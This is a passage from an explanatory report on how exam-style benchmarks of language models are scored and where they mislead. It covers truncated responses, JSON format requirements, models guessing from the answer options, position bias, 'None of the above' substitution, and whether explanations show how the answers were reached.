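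Rerunning failed calls is usually fair, because a network fault has nothing to do with the model's knowledge of physics. Scoring them as wrong can create a large false effect, as Kassis's comparison of short and long prompts showed. Refusals are part of the model's behaviour, and some role descriptions provoke them. Counting refusals as wrong measures how useful the model is on the exam, but reporting them separately keeps readers from mistaking them for a lack of knowledge.

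It is harder to decide whether a cut-off response should count as the model's failure or the tester's, because the tester sets the limit but the length of the response depends on the model. In Verma's GSM8K test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens, 51.6% with 256, 92.0% with 512 and 93.2% with 1,024. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average response length only from 290 to 293, because most responses had already ended. With hidden reasoning switched on and a limit of 256, the model used all 256 tokens for reasoning every time and scored 8.4%.

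The same token limit can also affect models differently. Akimitsu found that hidden reasoning counted against the limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, which returned more than 20,000 tokens on some calls. The economics exam therefore used a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of the planned 8,000.

Other researchers have handled cut-off responses in different ways. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) describes reruns with limits of up to 6,144 tokens, after which 185 of 8,640 responses were still incomplete and counted as unsuccessful. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) likewise counts a response as wrong if it uses up 32,768 tokens without giving an answer, but distinguishes it from requests that returned nothing. *Seeking in Space* (2026) excludes a model's result in a setting from the ranking if cut-offs and similar failures affect more than 15% of its responses there.

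Dropping cut-off responses is the riskiest choice when they are common. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors, dropped them, which removed about 12% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses and none of GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's, so the models were no longer compared on the same prompts. On an exam, this would probably inflate the score of a model that often runs out of space, since hard questions tend to need longer reasoning. The choice hardly matters when few answers are missing, as in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), where the excluded unreadable replies and refusals made up only 71 of 102,048 responses.

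### Does a required format lower accuracy?

Testers can avoid many reading problems by requiring a format that software reads easily. A common one is JSON, which stores data in labelled fields, such as {"answer": "A"}. The prompt can simply ask for it. The software can also enforce it, by blocking every token that would break the format and rescaling the probabilities of the rest:

p′(token) ∝ p(token) if the format allows the token, and 0 otherwise

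If the JSON format has a field for the answer letter but none for reasoning, the model has to answer without visible working. Even with a reasoning field, it has to produce valid JSON while it works on the question.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with JSON and three other formats on GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics and logic puzzles, with hidden reasoning off. All six open-weight models were less accurate on average in those four formats than in free text. Qwen3-32B scored 52.0% on GPQA in free text, 7.1 points less when the prompt asked for JSON and 7.4 points less when the software also enforced it. But only seven of the 48 comparisons on GPQA were statistically significant, against 41 of 48 in mathematics.

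Accuracy was 61.5% with free text and 57.3% with the required formats. Poor readability doesn't explain the loss, because when the program couldn't read the required format, it searched the reply for an answer anyway. Enforcing the formats raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Most structured replies were shorter than their free-text counterparts, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. The format probably interfered with the written reasoning.

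Part of a measured loss can still come from scoring. In mathematics, the researchers' first scoring program missed correct answers inside the formatting, which exaggerated the loss. When they had a model judge the answers instead, the measured loss was smaller.

Newer commercial models mostly avoided losing accuracy when asked to answer in JSON. On GPQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.0 points higher in JSON than in free text, GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.2 points higher, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.5 points lower.

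Researchers disagree about whether scores fall mainly because the model is asked for a format or because software enforces it. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the request, which lowered the open models' scores by 3.9 points on average, while enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Verma found little loss from the request but a loss of between 1.2 and 25.3 points from enforcement. Which matters more probably depends on the model and the software. GPT-5.4 nano lost almost nothing in mathematics when asked for XML (another format with labelled fields), but it lost 59 points when the software enforced the format, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem.

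*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) supports the view that room for reasoning matters most. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored nine points lower in the provider's ordinary JSON mode, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the software forced it to answer with a function call (a set of values for another program), it wrote no reasoning first and its accuracy fell to 10%.

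The remedy is to let the model reason before it formats its answer. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with direct formatting and worsened it in two. For an exam, a tester can let the model explain its answer freely and then put only the final letter into JSON.

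### What a report should give

A report should state the exact rule used to extract answers, including how it handles responses with two letters or none. It should also give the share of unreadable responses for each model and prompt, with refusals, truncated responses and failed calls listed separately. Readers can then work out how far the missing answers could have moved the score.

The program's readings also need to be compared with human readings, because a response that the program misreads is not counted as unreadable. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It also advises using the same scoring criteria for every model, even when the prompts differ.

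*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) lists the patterns its program uses to find answers and counts any reply the program can't read as wrong. A hand check of 200 responses found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports a similar check of 100 responses read by a language model. That check found one clear error, in a response that had changed course partway through, and one doubtful case.

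A sample of 200 responses is large enough to reveal gross failures but can miss a bias of a few points. Three errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The errors may also be more common in one kind of response. If half of the 200 responses included explanations and all three errors were among them, the error rate would be 3% for explained responses and zero for the rest. A tester who compares two prompts should therefore check a separate sample from each.

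## What the answer options give away

A multiple-choice score may overstate a model's knowledge, even if the tester reads every response correctly, because the options include the right answer. A model can often pick out that answer without being able to produce it unaided.

### Ways to find the key

On the half-life question from the radiation oncology physics exam, a candidate who can't rearrange the formula can still find the answer by substituting each option into it. Of 12, 8, 4 and 3 hours, only 3 fits, since 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2.

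Candidates can also recognise an answer they couldn't have recalled, or eliminate the options they know are wrong and choose what is left. Sometimes the correct answer stands out by its length or style, because the exam writer qualified it more carefully than the wrong ones. A candidate with no idea can favour one position, such as always choosing C, which helps if the writer put the correct answer there too often.

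Competent people also recognise right answers, eliminate wrong ones and work backwards from the options, all of which take some knowledge of the subject. These methods become a problem when a reader takes the score as evidence that a model can answer without a list of options, as a doctor examining a patient has to. Choosing an option by its length, style or position takes no knowledge of medicine or physics, so marks gained that way undermine the score whatever the reader wants to conclude from it.

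Guessing from the options sometimes takes knowledge of the subject. Someone who sees only the options "neutrons, protons, electrons, positrons" may notice that neutrons are the only ones without a charge and guess that the hidden question asks for the exception. That guess requires some knowledge of physics, but it doesn't require working out the answer to the question.

Testers measure these effects by hiding part of the question. In a stem-only test, the model gets the stem without the options and writes its own answer. An options-only test gives the model only the options, and it has to guess which one is the key.

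### Hiding the options

In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) gave models 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging, drawn mainly from textbooks and from manuals and course materials for GE scanners. When shown the answer options, five models scored between 93.2% and 97.1%. Four of them then answered the same questions without options, and another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared their answers with the answer key. GPT-5.4 fell from 97.1% to 60.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 96.6% to 61.1%, and the older open model Llama 3.3 70B from 93.2% to 37.1%.

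| Topic | GPT-5.4, with options | GPT-5.4, stem only | Llama 3.3 70B, with options | Llama 3.3 70B, stem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation times and contrast | 100.0% | 95.5% | 98.5% | 76.1% |
| Pulse sequences | 98.2% | 78.2% | 94.5% | 54.8% |
| Safety | 98.6% | 69.0% | 98.6% | 34.5% |
| GE scanner operations | 94.6% | 29.8% | 88.7% | 13.8% |

The drop depended heavily on the topic. GPT-5.4 could explain the basic physics almost as well as it could pick the right answer, but it could rarely say how to operate a GE scanner. On safety, the two models were level when given answer options and 34.5 points apart without them, so the multiple-choice score would not have helped a hospital choose between them on that topic.

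Part of the drop comes from Grok's marking errors. A human marker agreed with Grok on 122 of 136 answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements Grok had rejected an answer that the human accepted. In that sample, Grok's errors lowered the score by about nine points. Radau estimates the loss over the whole exam at two to three points. Either figure leaves most of GPT-5.4's 37-point drop unexplained.

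Some questions may also be hard to answer without their options. Radau reworded 16 questions to remove phrases such as "in the options below", and added a note about the type of scanner to the questions on GE equipment. But a question can still allow a reasonable answer that doesn't match the answer key. When asked about a GE technique for parallel imaging, Sonnet answered GRAPPA, a term linked to other manufacturers, instead of GE's term, ARC. Sonnet didn't retrieve the GE term, but it may still have understood the technique.

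The multiple-choice scores were probably too high as well. In 84.9% of the questions, the correct answer was more than 1.3 times as long as the average wrong one. On the harder questions, all five models scored higher when the correct answer was long, by 8.3 to 20.0 points, with the largest gap for Llama. Radau points out that this doesn't prove the models used length as a cue, since those questions may have been easier for other reasons. If they did use it, part of the drop in scores without answer options comes from losing that cue, not from failing to recall the subject.

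Radau also showed the models one wrong option, introduced by "I think the answer is", and asked whether they agreed. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 60.3% to 67.4% and the other three models' scores by 2.4 to 4.8 points. Even a wrong option can therefore help, perhaps because it shows what kind of answer is expected.

Scores on medical questions drop similarly without answer options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on 2,576 questions from medical exams and practice banks. The average score fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, and the two models specially trained for medicine had the largest falls. Students also find questions harder without options, as Balepur and colleagues note in their review of multiple-choice testing, so a drop is normal. Radau didn't test people on MRI-Eval, so its results can't show whether the models' drop is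 unusually large.

### Hiding the question

Ovcharov ran an options-only test on all 11,990 questions that Ukraine's judicial commission published for its exam. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Civil Code can recognise "minor" as the Code's wording without seeing the question.

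Claude Haiku 4.5 received each set of options eight times, in random orders, and chose the correct answer 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its correct answers were concentrated in certain questions. It answered 1,419 questions correctly all eight times, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

Deleting the questions that one model can guess from the answer options can leave many that a stronger model can still guess. Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku had guessed correctly in at least five of eight attempts, along with a few for which it had given too few readable answers, and kept 8,128. Given only the options for these, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%.

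The most likely explanation for this is that the stronger models know enough law to tell which option sounds like a real rule. Simple tricks don't explain it. Always choosing the longest option would score 27.8% on the full exam, and always choosing A would score 28.9%. Searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the options, and answering only when exactly one option appeared, would score 12.8%. Ovcharov also found no evidence that the models were recalling the published exam.

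The options-only result means that 25% is the wrong baseline for GPT-5.6 on this exam. It doesn't mean that half of the model's marks were undeserved when it scored about 96% with the question visible, because the model may still use the question even when it could guess the correct answer without it. A Ukrainian lawyer might also beat 25% from the options alone, but Ovcharov didn't test any people.

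### Correcting for a favourite position

An options-only score above 25% can come from habit instead of knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the 8,128 questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the key in 29% of them. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated the score each model would get if its answers had nothing to do with the content of the options:

habit score = Σⱼ qⱼgⱼ

Here qⱼ is the share of the model's answers that fall in position j, and gⱼ is the share of correct answers in that position. For Llama, A contributes about 0.92 × 0.29 and the other letters add small amounts, for a total of 28.7%. Subtracting this total from the measured score leaves the part that comes from reading the options.

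| Model | Options-only score | Habit score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 points |

The excess uses unrounded scores. Without the correction, Llama would look almost as good at guessing as Sonnet. Leaving out Haiku, the other 13 models Ovcharov tested all scored within 3.1 points of their habit scores.

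A more direct check is to put the correct answer in each position in turn. If a model picks position j at a rate qⱼ regardless of content, its accuracy with the correct answer in that position is also qⱼ. The four rates add up to one, so the average accuracy is exactly 25%, however uneven they are. Any accuracy above 25% comes from the content.

On 400 questions, Sonnet chose the correct answer 12.2% of the time when it came first and 65.0% when it came last, which shows a strong preference for the last position over the first. Its average of 35.7% was higher than chance would explain, so it also used the content of the options. GPT-5.6 scored about 50% wherever the correct answer was placed. Amazon's Nova Pro also favored some positions, but its average of 27.1% could be explained by chance.

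Researchers disagree about what causes such preferences. A 2024 study by Chujie Zheng and others, cited by Ovcharov, found that 20 models preferred particular option letters and traced this to extra probability on the letter tokens. Results for Sonnet suggest that both position and label matter. It chose the first option 9% to 10% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or numbers, which a label effect alone wouldn't explain. But it chose the last option 31% of the time with numbers and 48% with Cyrillic letters.

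### Options that reveal nothing

GPT-5.6 and Sonnet, which both did well on the judges' options, did no better than chance on LEXam, a set of questions from Swiss university law exams. Shown only the answer options for 1,655 four-option questions, both models scored 22.8%. GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% when it could also see the questions.

LEXam's stems contain a numbered list of statements, and the options, at most 33 characters long, only refer to that list, as in "i and iii" or "none of the statements". When the tester hides the stem, the options contain no law to judge. In the judges' exam, each option is a complete legal statement that can sound right or wrong by itself. The format therefore explains the difference better than the subject does, although the comparison covers only two exams.

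A tester could rewrite the neutron question in this way by listing the four particles in the stem as i to iv and offering "i only", "i and ii", "ii and iii" and "all of them". Nobody could then spot the uncharged particle from the options alone. But a candidate who could see the stem and knew that an electric field accelerates protons could still rule out three of the four options.

### Guessing the hidden question

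Models could beat chance using the answer options alone before reasoning models were common. In 2024, Balepur and two other researchers gave models only the options from three sets of questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer, and the researchers found no evidence that this came from memorising the questions.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 newer models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam. All 12 scored well above chance when shown only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason significantly raised these options-only scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and exam, compared with at least 25 when the models could also see the questions. Ovcharov found the same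 difference for Sonnet on the judges' exam. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score from 73.8% to 80.5% with the question. Without the question, its score rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could have been chance.

The models' written reasoning suggests how they were guessing. In 180 examples from ARC, Balepur and colleagues found models recalling facts about the options, ruling out false ones, looking for patterns and guessing what the question was. Some reasons were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, and answers based on such cues were more likely to be wrong. When a model guessed the question and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original question in 83% of cases on ARC, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. The explanations passed the researchers' checks, but they may not show how a model really chose, and the researchers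 treat them as tentative evidence.

Nananukul and Kejriwal had models try to reconstruct medical questions from their answer options, and the strongest succeeded on about one in four. They treat this as a sign of memorisation, but acknowledge that a model may be able to infer a question from distinctive options. The results on ARC make inference more plausible. The models' medical scores also didn't fall much on the questions they couldn't reconstruct.

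A model's score from the answer options alone can't show by itself whether an exam is faulty. The model can answer correctly by working out the hidden question, which uses the subject knowledge the exam is meant to test, or by a shortcut such as picking the longest option. The concern is greatest when including the question barely raises the score. When they answered SuperGPQA without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well from the options alone as they did with the question included.

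### Replacing the key with "None of the above"

Another way to test whether a model relies on recognising the correct answer is to remove it. Holmes and colleagues replaced the correct option in every radiation oncology question with "None of the above choices is the correct answer." A model could then earn the mark only by rejecting the other options.

GPT-4 scored 55% when it explained its answers first, compared with an average of about 76% on the original exam without explanations. On the calculation questions, explaining raised its score from zero to 65%, which was one correct answer fewer than on the original exam with explanations. Calculating the answer first allowed it to detect that the number wasn't among the options.

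The physicists couldn't take this version, because people would soon notice that "None of the above" was always right. GPT-4 could have noticed too, since it received the questions in batches. In 2024, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by sending each question separately and changing the position of "None of the above". All five of their models still scored much lower than on the original exam. Asking for an explanation raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the calculations from 24% to 68%. But o1-preview and GPT-4o, which did best on the changed exam, gained only about a point overall.

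*None of the Others* (2025) proposes this kind of substitution as a general way to separate reasoning from memorisation. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 100 questions from MedQA, the US medical licensing set. A clinician checked each changed question and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now correct for 68 of them. Of those 68, DeepSeek-R1 answered 63 correctly before the change and 57 after it, while o3-mini fell from 65 to 54 and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three models each got between 18 and 25 fewer right.

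Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns, because removing the correct option doesn't change the clinical reasoning a question requires. The two reasoning models' scores fell least, which is consistent with this. But the clinician rejected almost a third of the changed questions, which shows how easily the substitution can go wrong. If a question asks for the best treatment and the tester removes it, the second-best treatment may become the right answer. Neither physics study describes a similar check, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been defensible.

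### Does the changed question test something else?

To pick a key that is present, a candidate only has to find it more convincing than the other options. To pick "None of the above", the candidate has to be sure that every other option is wrong. If a candidate can confidently reject each of d distractors with probability r, and the rejections are independent, then

P(choosing "None of the above") = r^d

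If r is 90% and there are three distractors, this is 73%. The same candidate might nearly always recognise the key on the original question. Someone who reasons well but isn't certain about everything could therefore score 20 points lower.

Models may also avoid choosing "None of the above". *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that models answering questions about videos gave this option a probability near zero even when it was right. The exact wording can matter too. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered arithmetic questions with five options, and the last option was always correct. On the same arithmetic, it scored 16.7% when that option read "Something else" and 32.3% when it read "None of the above".

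*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option while keeping the correct answer changed scores on ARC and MedQA only slightly. The drop in scores in the substitution tests therefore probably comes from the missing correct answer, not from the unusual option.

Kim and Jung (2026) answer part of the objection in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They used 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, after screening out those where another option might be valid. They removed the correct option from each question, told the models to abstain if no listed option was correct, and set a penalty for choosing a wrong one. To exclude questions a model couldn't solve anyway, they counted only those it had answered correctly in every run of the original exam.

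Even then, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% of the time. Ignorance of the subject can't easily explain this, and neither can a prompt that failed to mention that there might be no valid option. Mentioning this did reduce Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate of wrong choices to 9.1%, from 31.2% when the prompt stated only the penalty. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

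GPT-5-mini chose wrong options 42.2% of the time on a mixed set of MMLU subjects, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. The two sets differ in several ways, and Kim and Jung don't treat this as a controlled comparison. The gap is consistent with the results on the physics exam, where a model that could calculate the answer could also detect that it was missing from the options.

The substitution therefore measures whether a model can notice that every suggestion on a list is wrong, which is a useful skill if a doctor is using the model to choose between treatments. But the fall in the score doesn't measure how many of the original answers came from pattern matching. Without results from people, nobody knows how large a fall to expect from an expert.

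### Remedies and their costs

Shuffling the options is the easiest remedy. It stops a model from exploiting memorised letters or an uneven spread of correct answers across positions. To cancel a model's preference for certain positions exactly, the tester has to run each question with the correct answer in every position, which takes four times as many calls for a four-option exam. Shuffling also spoils options that refer to others, such as "both A and B", and it doesn't remove clues in the options' content. On 400 of the judges' questions, GPT-5.6 still found half the correct answers from the options alone after Ovcharov had removed every effect of position.

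Adding options lowers the score from blind guessing but can add new clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the correct answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on the four-option MMLU and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro. After correction for guessing, those scores are 19% and 34%, so MMLU-Pro's options gave away more. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, which may have made them easy to tell from the original correct answers. Both scores come from a model trained to exploit such clues. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

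Rewriting the distractors takes expert time and can overcorrect. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in 197 of the judges' questions with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Sonnet's options-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. The new options still give away information, because a model could gain marks by avoiding the ones it would otherwise choose. When Sonnet itself wrote the distractors for 113 questions, its options-only score was 38.1%, compared with 27.4% on the human-written originals. The sample is too small to be sure of the difference, but testers can easily avoid the risk by not using distractors written by the model family they are testing.

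Editing the options one question at a time can remove clues to the answer. An ARC question asked which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the correct answer by picking the only object that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", it chose the glass bottle. Someone has to find each clue and think of a replacement, which is practical for 100 questions but not for 12,000.

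Deleting the questions that models can guess removes a large part of the exam. Ovcharov's filter removed a third of the questions, and stronger models could still guess some of the rest. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies, which would remove even more.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a group of questions shares a pool of options. The model has to write "none" if the right answer isn't among the options it is given, so it can't rely on the right answer being there. This requires an additional check for ambiguity, because an option borrowed from another question may also be correct. A screening model is given the pool with the intended answer marked and checks whether any other option is also fully correct.

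The most thorough remedy is to drop the options and compare the model's free answer with a reference answer, which Chandak and colleagues call answer matching. A second model does the comparison. It doesn't have to solve the question, only to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. To test the method, they measured how well different ways of marking agreed with a trusted mark, using Scott's π:

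π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

π measures how much two markers agree beyond chance. If they agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, π is 0.8. On hard mathematics problems, where software could check free answers reliably, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it compared answers with a reference. The larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with a reference but only 0.72 without one. Marks from a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26, mostly because the tested model chose the correct option for problems that it couldn't solve without the options.

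On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, recent models that matched free answers against the reference answer agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Several models' rankings changed when matching replaced multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues found that matching cost no more than running the same exam as multiple choice.

Most of the extra work is in preparation. The tester has to remove or rewrite questions that are too vague to have one answer without their options, such as those that ask "which of these best describes" something. The tester also has to check the matching model against human markers, because a matcher can reject right answers, as Grok did on the MRI questions. Existing pass marks and human averages no longer apply, because they are based on questions with options.

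## Whether an explanation shows how the answer was reached

Testers often ask for an explanation to find out whether a model understands a subject or has only picked the right letter. The explanation helps only if somebody marks it. In studies that marked both answers and explanations, 13% to 50% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. Even a perfect explanation may be unrelated to how the model chose its answer.

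### Four properties of an explained answer

Ideally, the answer is correct, the reasoning is correct, the answer follows from the reasoning, and the reasoning caused the answer. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. The table shows how this could happen on the physics exam's half-life question, which gives half-lives of 6 hours (physical) and 2 hours (effective) and has 3 hours as its right answer. (The responses are invented.)

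| Property that fails | Response |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | The model works out 3 hours from the formula and chooses it, but the answer key wrongly lists 4 hours. |
| The reasoning is correct | The model divides 6 by 2. This is the wrong method, but with these numbers it happens to give 3 hours. |
| The answer follows from the reasoning | The model writes only that the biological half-life must be longer than 2 hours, and this leads it to pick the option nearest to 2. The statement is true, but it fits all four options. |
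| The reasoning caused the answer | The model writes out the correct calculation, but it had memorised the answer and would have chosen 3 hours whatever it wrote. |

If the reasoning in an explanation is sound and leads to the answer given, the answer is correct. It can then be marked wrong only if the answer key is wrong or the question allows more than one answer.

A tester can use an answer key to check whether the answer is correct. Judging the reasoning takes knowledge of the subject, while judging whether the answer follows from it mostly takes careful reading. To find out whether the reasoning caused the answer, the tester has to change something and see whether the answer changes too, because reading alone can't show this.

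### Right answers with wrong work

Frenkel and Emara (2023), in *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 47 questions from a practice exam for US mechanical engineers. On a question about the mechanics of materials, GPT-3.5 calculated a value of 2646.75, wrote that no option matched, and chose option C (1,320) as the closest. Another option was closer, but C was the correct answer, so GPT-3.5 got the mark even though its calculation was wrong and didn't support its choice.

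A question from a university heat transfer course asked for a sphere's Biot number, which engineers use to decide whether they can treat an object as having the same temperature throughout. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both used the sphere's radius where the course taught students to use a third of it, so their values were three times the one in the answer key. Frenkel and Emara consider this method acceptable and would not have marked it wrong on a free-response question. GPT-4 wrote that its value matched none of the options and that the question might contain an error, and it got no mark. GPT-3.5 got the mark because it chose the option marked correct, though it didn't mention the mismatch.

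On another heat transfer question, both models wrote the correct equation, which gives 16.7, but GPT-4 calculated 10.2 and GPT-3.5 calculated 1.36. A human examiner might still have given partial credit for the equation.

These are single cases from old models. *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations* gives a rate for a whole exam. A human reviewer checked GPT-4's explanations as well as its answers, with these results for 476 questions:

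| | Explanation correct | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 140 | 69 |
| Answer wrong | 46 | 221 |

GPT-4 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, but it got both the answer and the explanation right on only 29%, so a third of its correct answers had a wrong explanation. The totals don't show how often the answer and explanation marks disagreed. GPT-4 gave 209 correct answers and 186 correct explanations, a difference of only 23, but on 115 questions one was right and the other was wrong.

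Flawed reasoning behind correct answers was more common in olympiad mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked the reasoning behind 117 correct answers and found it sound in 58. They counted incomplete arguments as flawed, which is a stricter standard than most professional exams would apply.

More recent models make the same kind of mistake on medical questions. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency? (2026)* asked four open models to give a reason for every option on questions from the Spanish medical residency exam. Qwen3-8B gave a wrong reason for rejecting at least one distractor in 38% of its correct answers. The larger models did so less often, Gemma-3-27B in 13%, MedGemma-27B in 15% and Qwen3-14B in 19%. The models' confidence was no lower on these answers, so a tester couldn't use it to find them.

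These rates partly reflect how many reasons each model had to give. If a model has to reject three distractors and gets each reason wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then

P(at least one wrong reason) = 1 − (1 − e)³

A rate of 13% corresponds to an e of about 4.5%, and a rate of 38% to about 15%. A model can also reject a wrong option for a bad reason and still have a good reason for choosing the correct one.

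### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

On the graduate economics exam, Akimitsu marked the reasoning as well as the answers. The judge model, Grok 4.3, compared the requested explanations with worked solutions. Half of the prompts included an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not change the answer or the method.

| Version of the problem | Explanation requested | Answer correct | Reasoning correct |
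|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 55.2% | |
| With irrelevant passage | No | 43.6% | |
| Clean | Yes | 62.2% | 57.9% |
| With irrelevant passage | Yes | 49.1% | 45.9% |

The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average (standard error 2.7), and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for explanations raised accuracy with and without the passage but didn't make the models harder to mislead, even though writing out the steps might be expected to show that the passage plays no part in them. The loss was 11.6 points without a request for an explanation and 13.1 points with one, a difference small enough to be chance. Hidden reasoning didn't clearly help either. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, but the difference was not significant.

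On the clean problems, 62.2% of the answers and 57.9% of the reasoning were correct. The 4.3-point difference understates how many responses had the right answer but wrong reasoning because, as on the Taiwanese exam, responses with the wrong answer but right reasoning partly offset them.

Akimitsu also counted a missing explanation as incorrect reasoning, and 6.8% of the responses had none. In a pilot run, GPT-5.5 often used several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning and then replied with a single word or number. The reasoning was correct in 57.9% of all responses, which is 62.1% of those that contained an explanation. The second figure is almost the same as the overall share of correct answers, so missing explanations could account for the whole gap between correct answers and correct reasoning.

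Wrong reasoning usually still led logically to the answer. When models explained their answers without being asked, Grok rated the reasoning correct in 56% of cases and rated the answer as following from the reasoning in 93%. In at least 37% of cases (93 − 56), therefore, the answer followed from flawed reasoning, and a reader who checked only whether the explanation was coherent would accept it.

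The passage lowered the share of correct reasoning by 12 points, about as much as it lowered accuracy. Akimitsu concludes that the passage led the model to reason incorrectly, and that this reasoning then produced the wrong answer. This is plausible for problems that take several steps, but the figures would look the same if the passage had first led the model to a wrong answer and the model had then written a derivation to fit it.

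To check Grok's grading, Akimitsu had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regrade a sample of the explained responses. For 97.6% of 2,634 responses, the two models agreed on whether the answer was correct. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.95. This is good evidence for the accuracy figures, but the comparison didn't cover the reasoning marks, which depend on Grok's judgement.

### Scoring the reasoning on a law school test

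Ku scored the reasoning in more detail in a pilot study of 209 questions from the Law School Admission Test. The test's official explanations state why each of the five options is right or wrong. For each option, a model's reasoning earned one point for the right verdict and a second point if it also gave the official reason. The total was divided by ten to give a score from 0 to 1. Reasoning averaged 0.89 when it led to a correct answer and 0.47 when it led to a wrong one.

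The scoring method creates much of this gap. A model that argues for a wrong option gets at least two verdicts wrong, because it accepts that option and fails to accept the correct one. It can then earn at most three points for verdicts and three for reasons, a score of 0.6. A model with the right verdict on all five options scores 0.5 from its verdicts alone.

A fairer comparison would use the share of right verdicts that came with the right reason, but the averages give only a range for it. A score of 0.89 is 8.9 points, of which at most 5 are for verdicts, so at least 3.9 are for reasons. That puts the share between 78% and 100%. For reasoning that led to a wrong answer, the same calculation gives 57% (1.7 out of 3) to 100%. The ranges overlap, so the reasons may have been equally good in both groups.

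The score was still useful for choosing between answers. Ku trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, to predict it, then used the predictions to choose among five attempts at each of 77 new questions. This gave 49 correct answers, compared with 43 by majority vote and 40 from the first attempt. However, the prompt also asked the trained model to name the best answer, so it may have learned to recognise right answers rather than good reasoning.

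### Testing whether the reasoning caused the answer

One way to test whether a model's written steps affect its answer is to edit the steps and see whether the answer changes. When Zhu and colleagues altered a carried digit in a multiplication, the model's final product changed too. Another way is to add something to the prompt that sways the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

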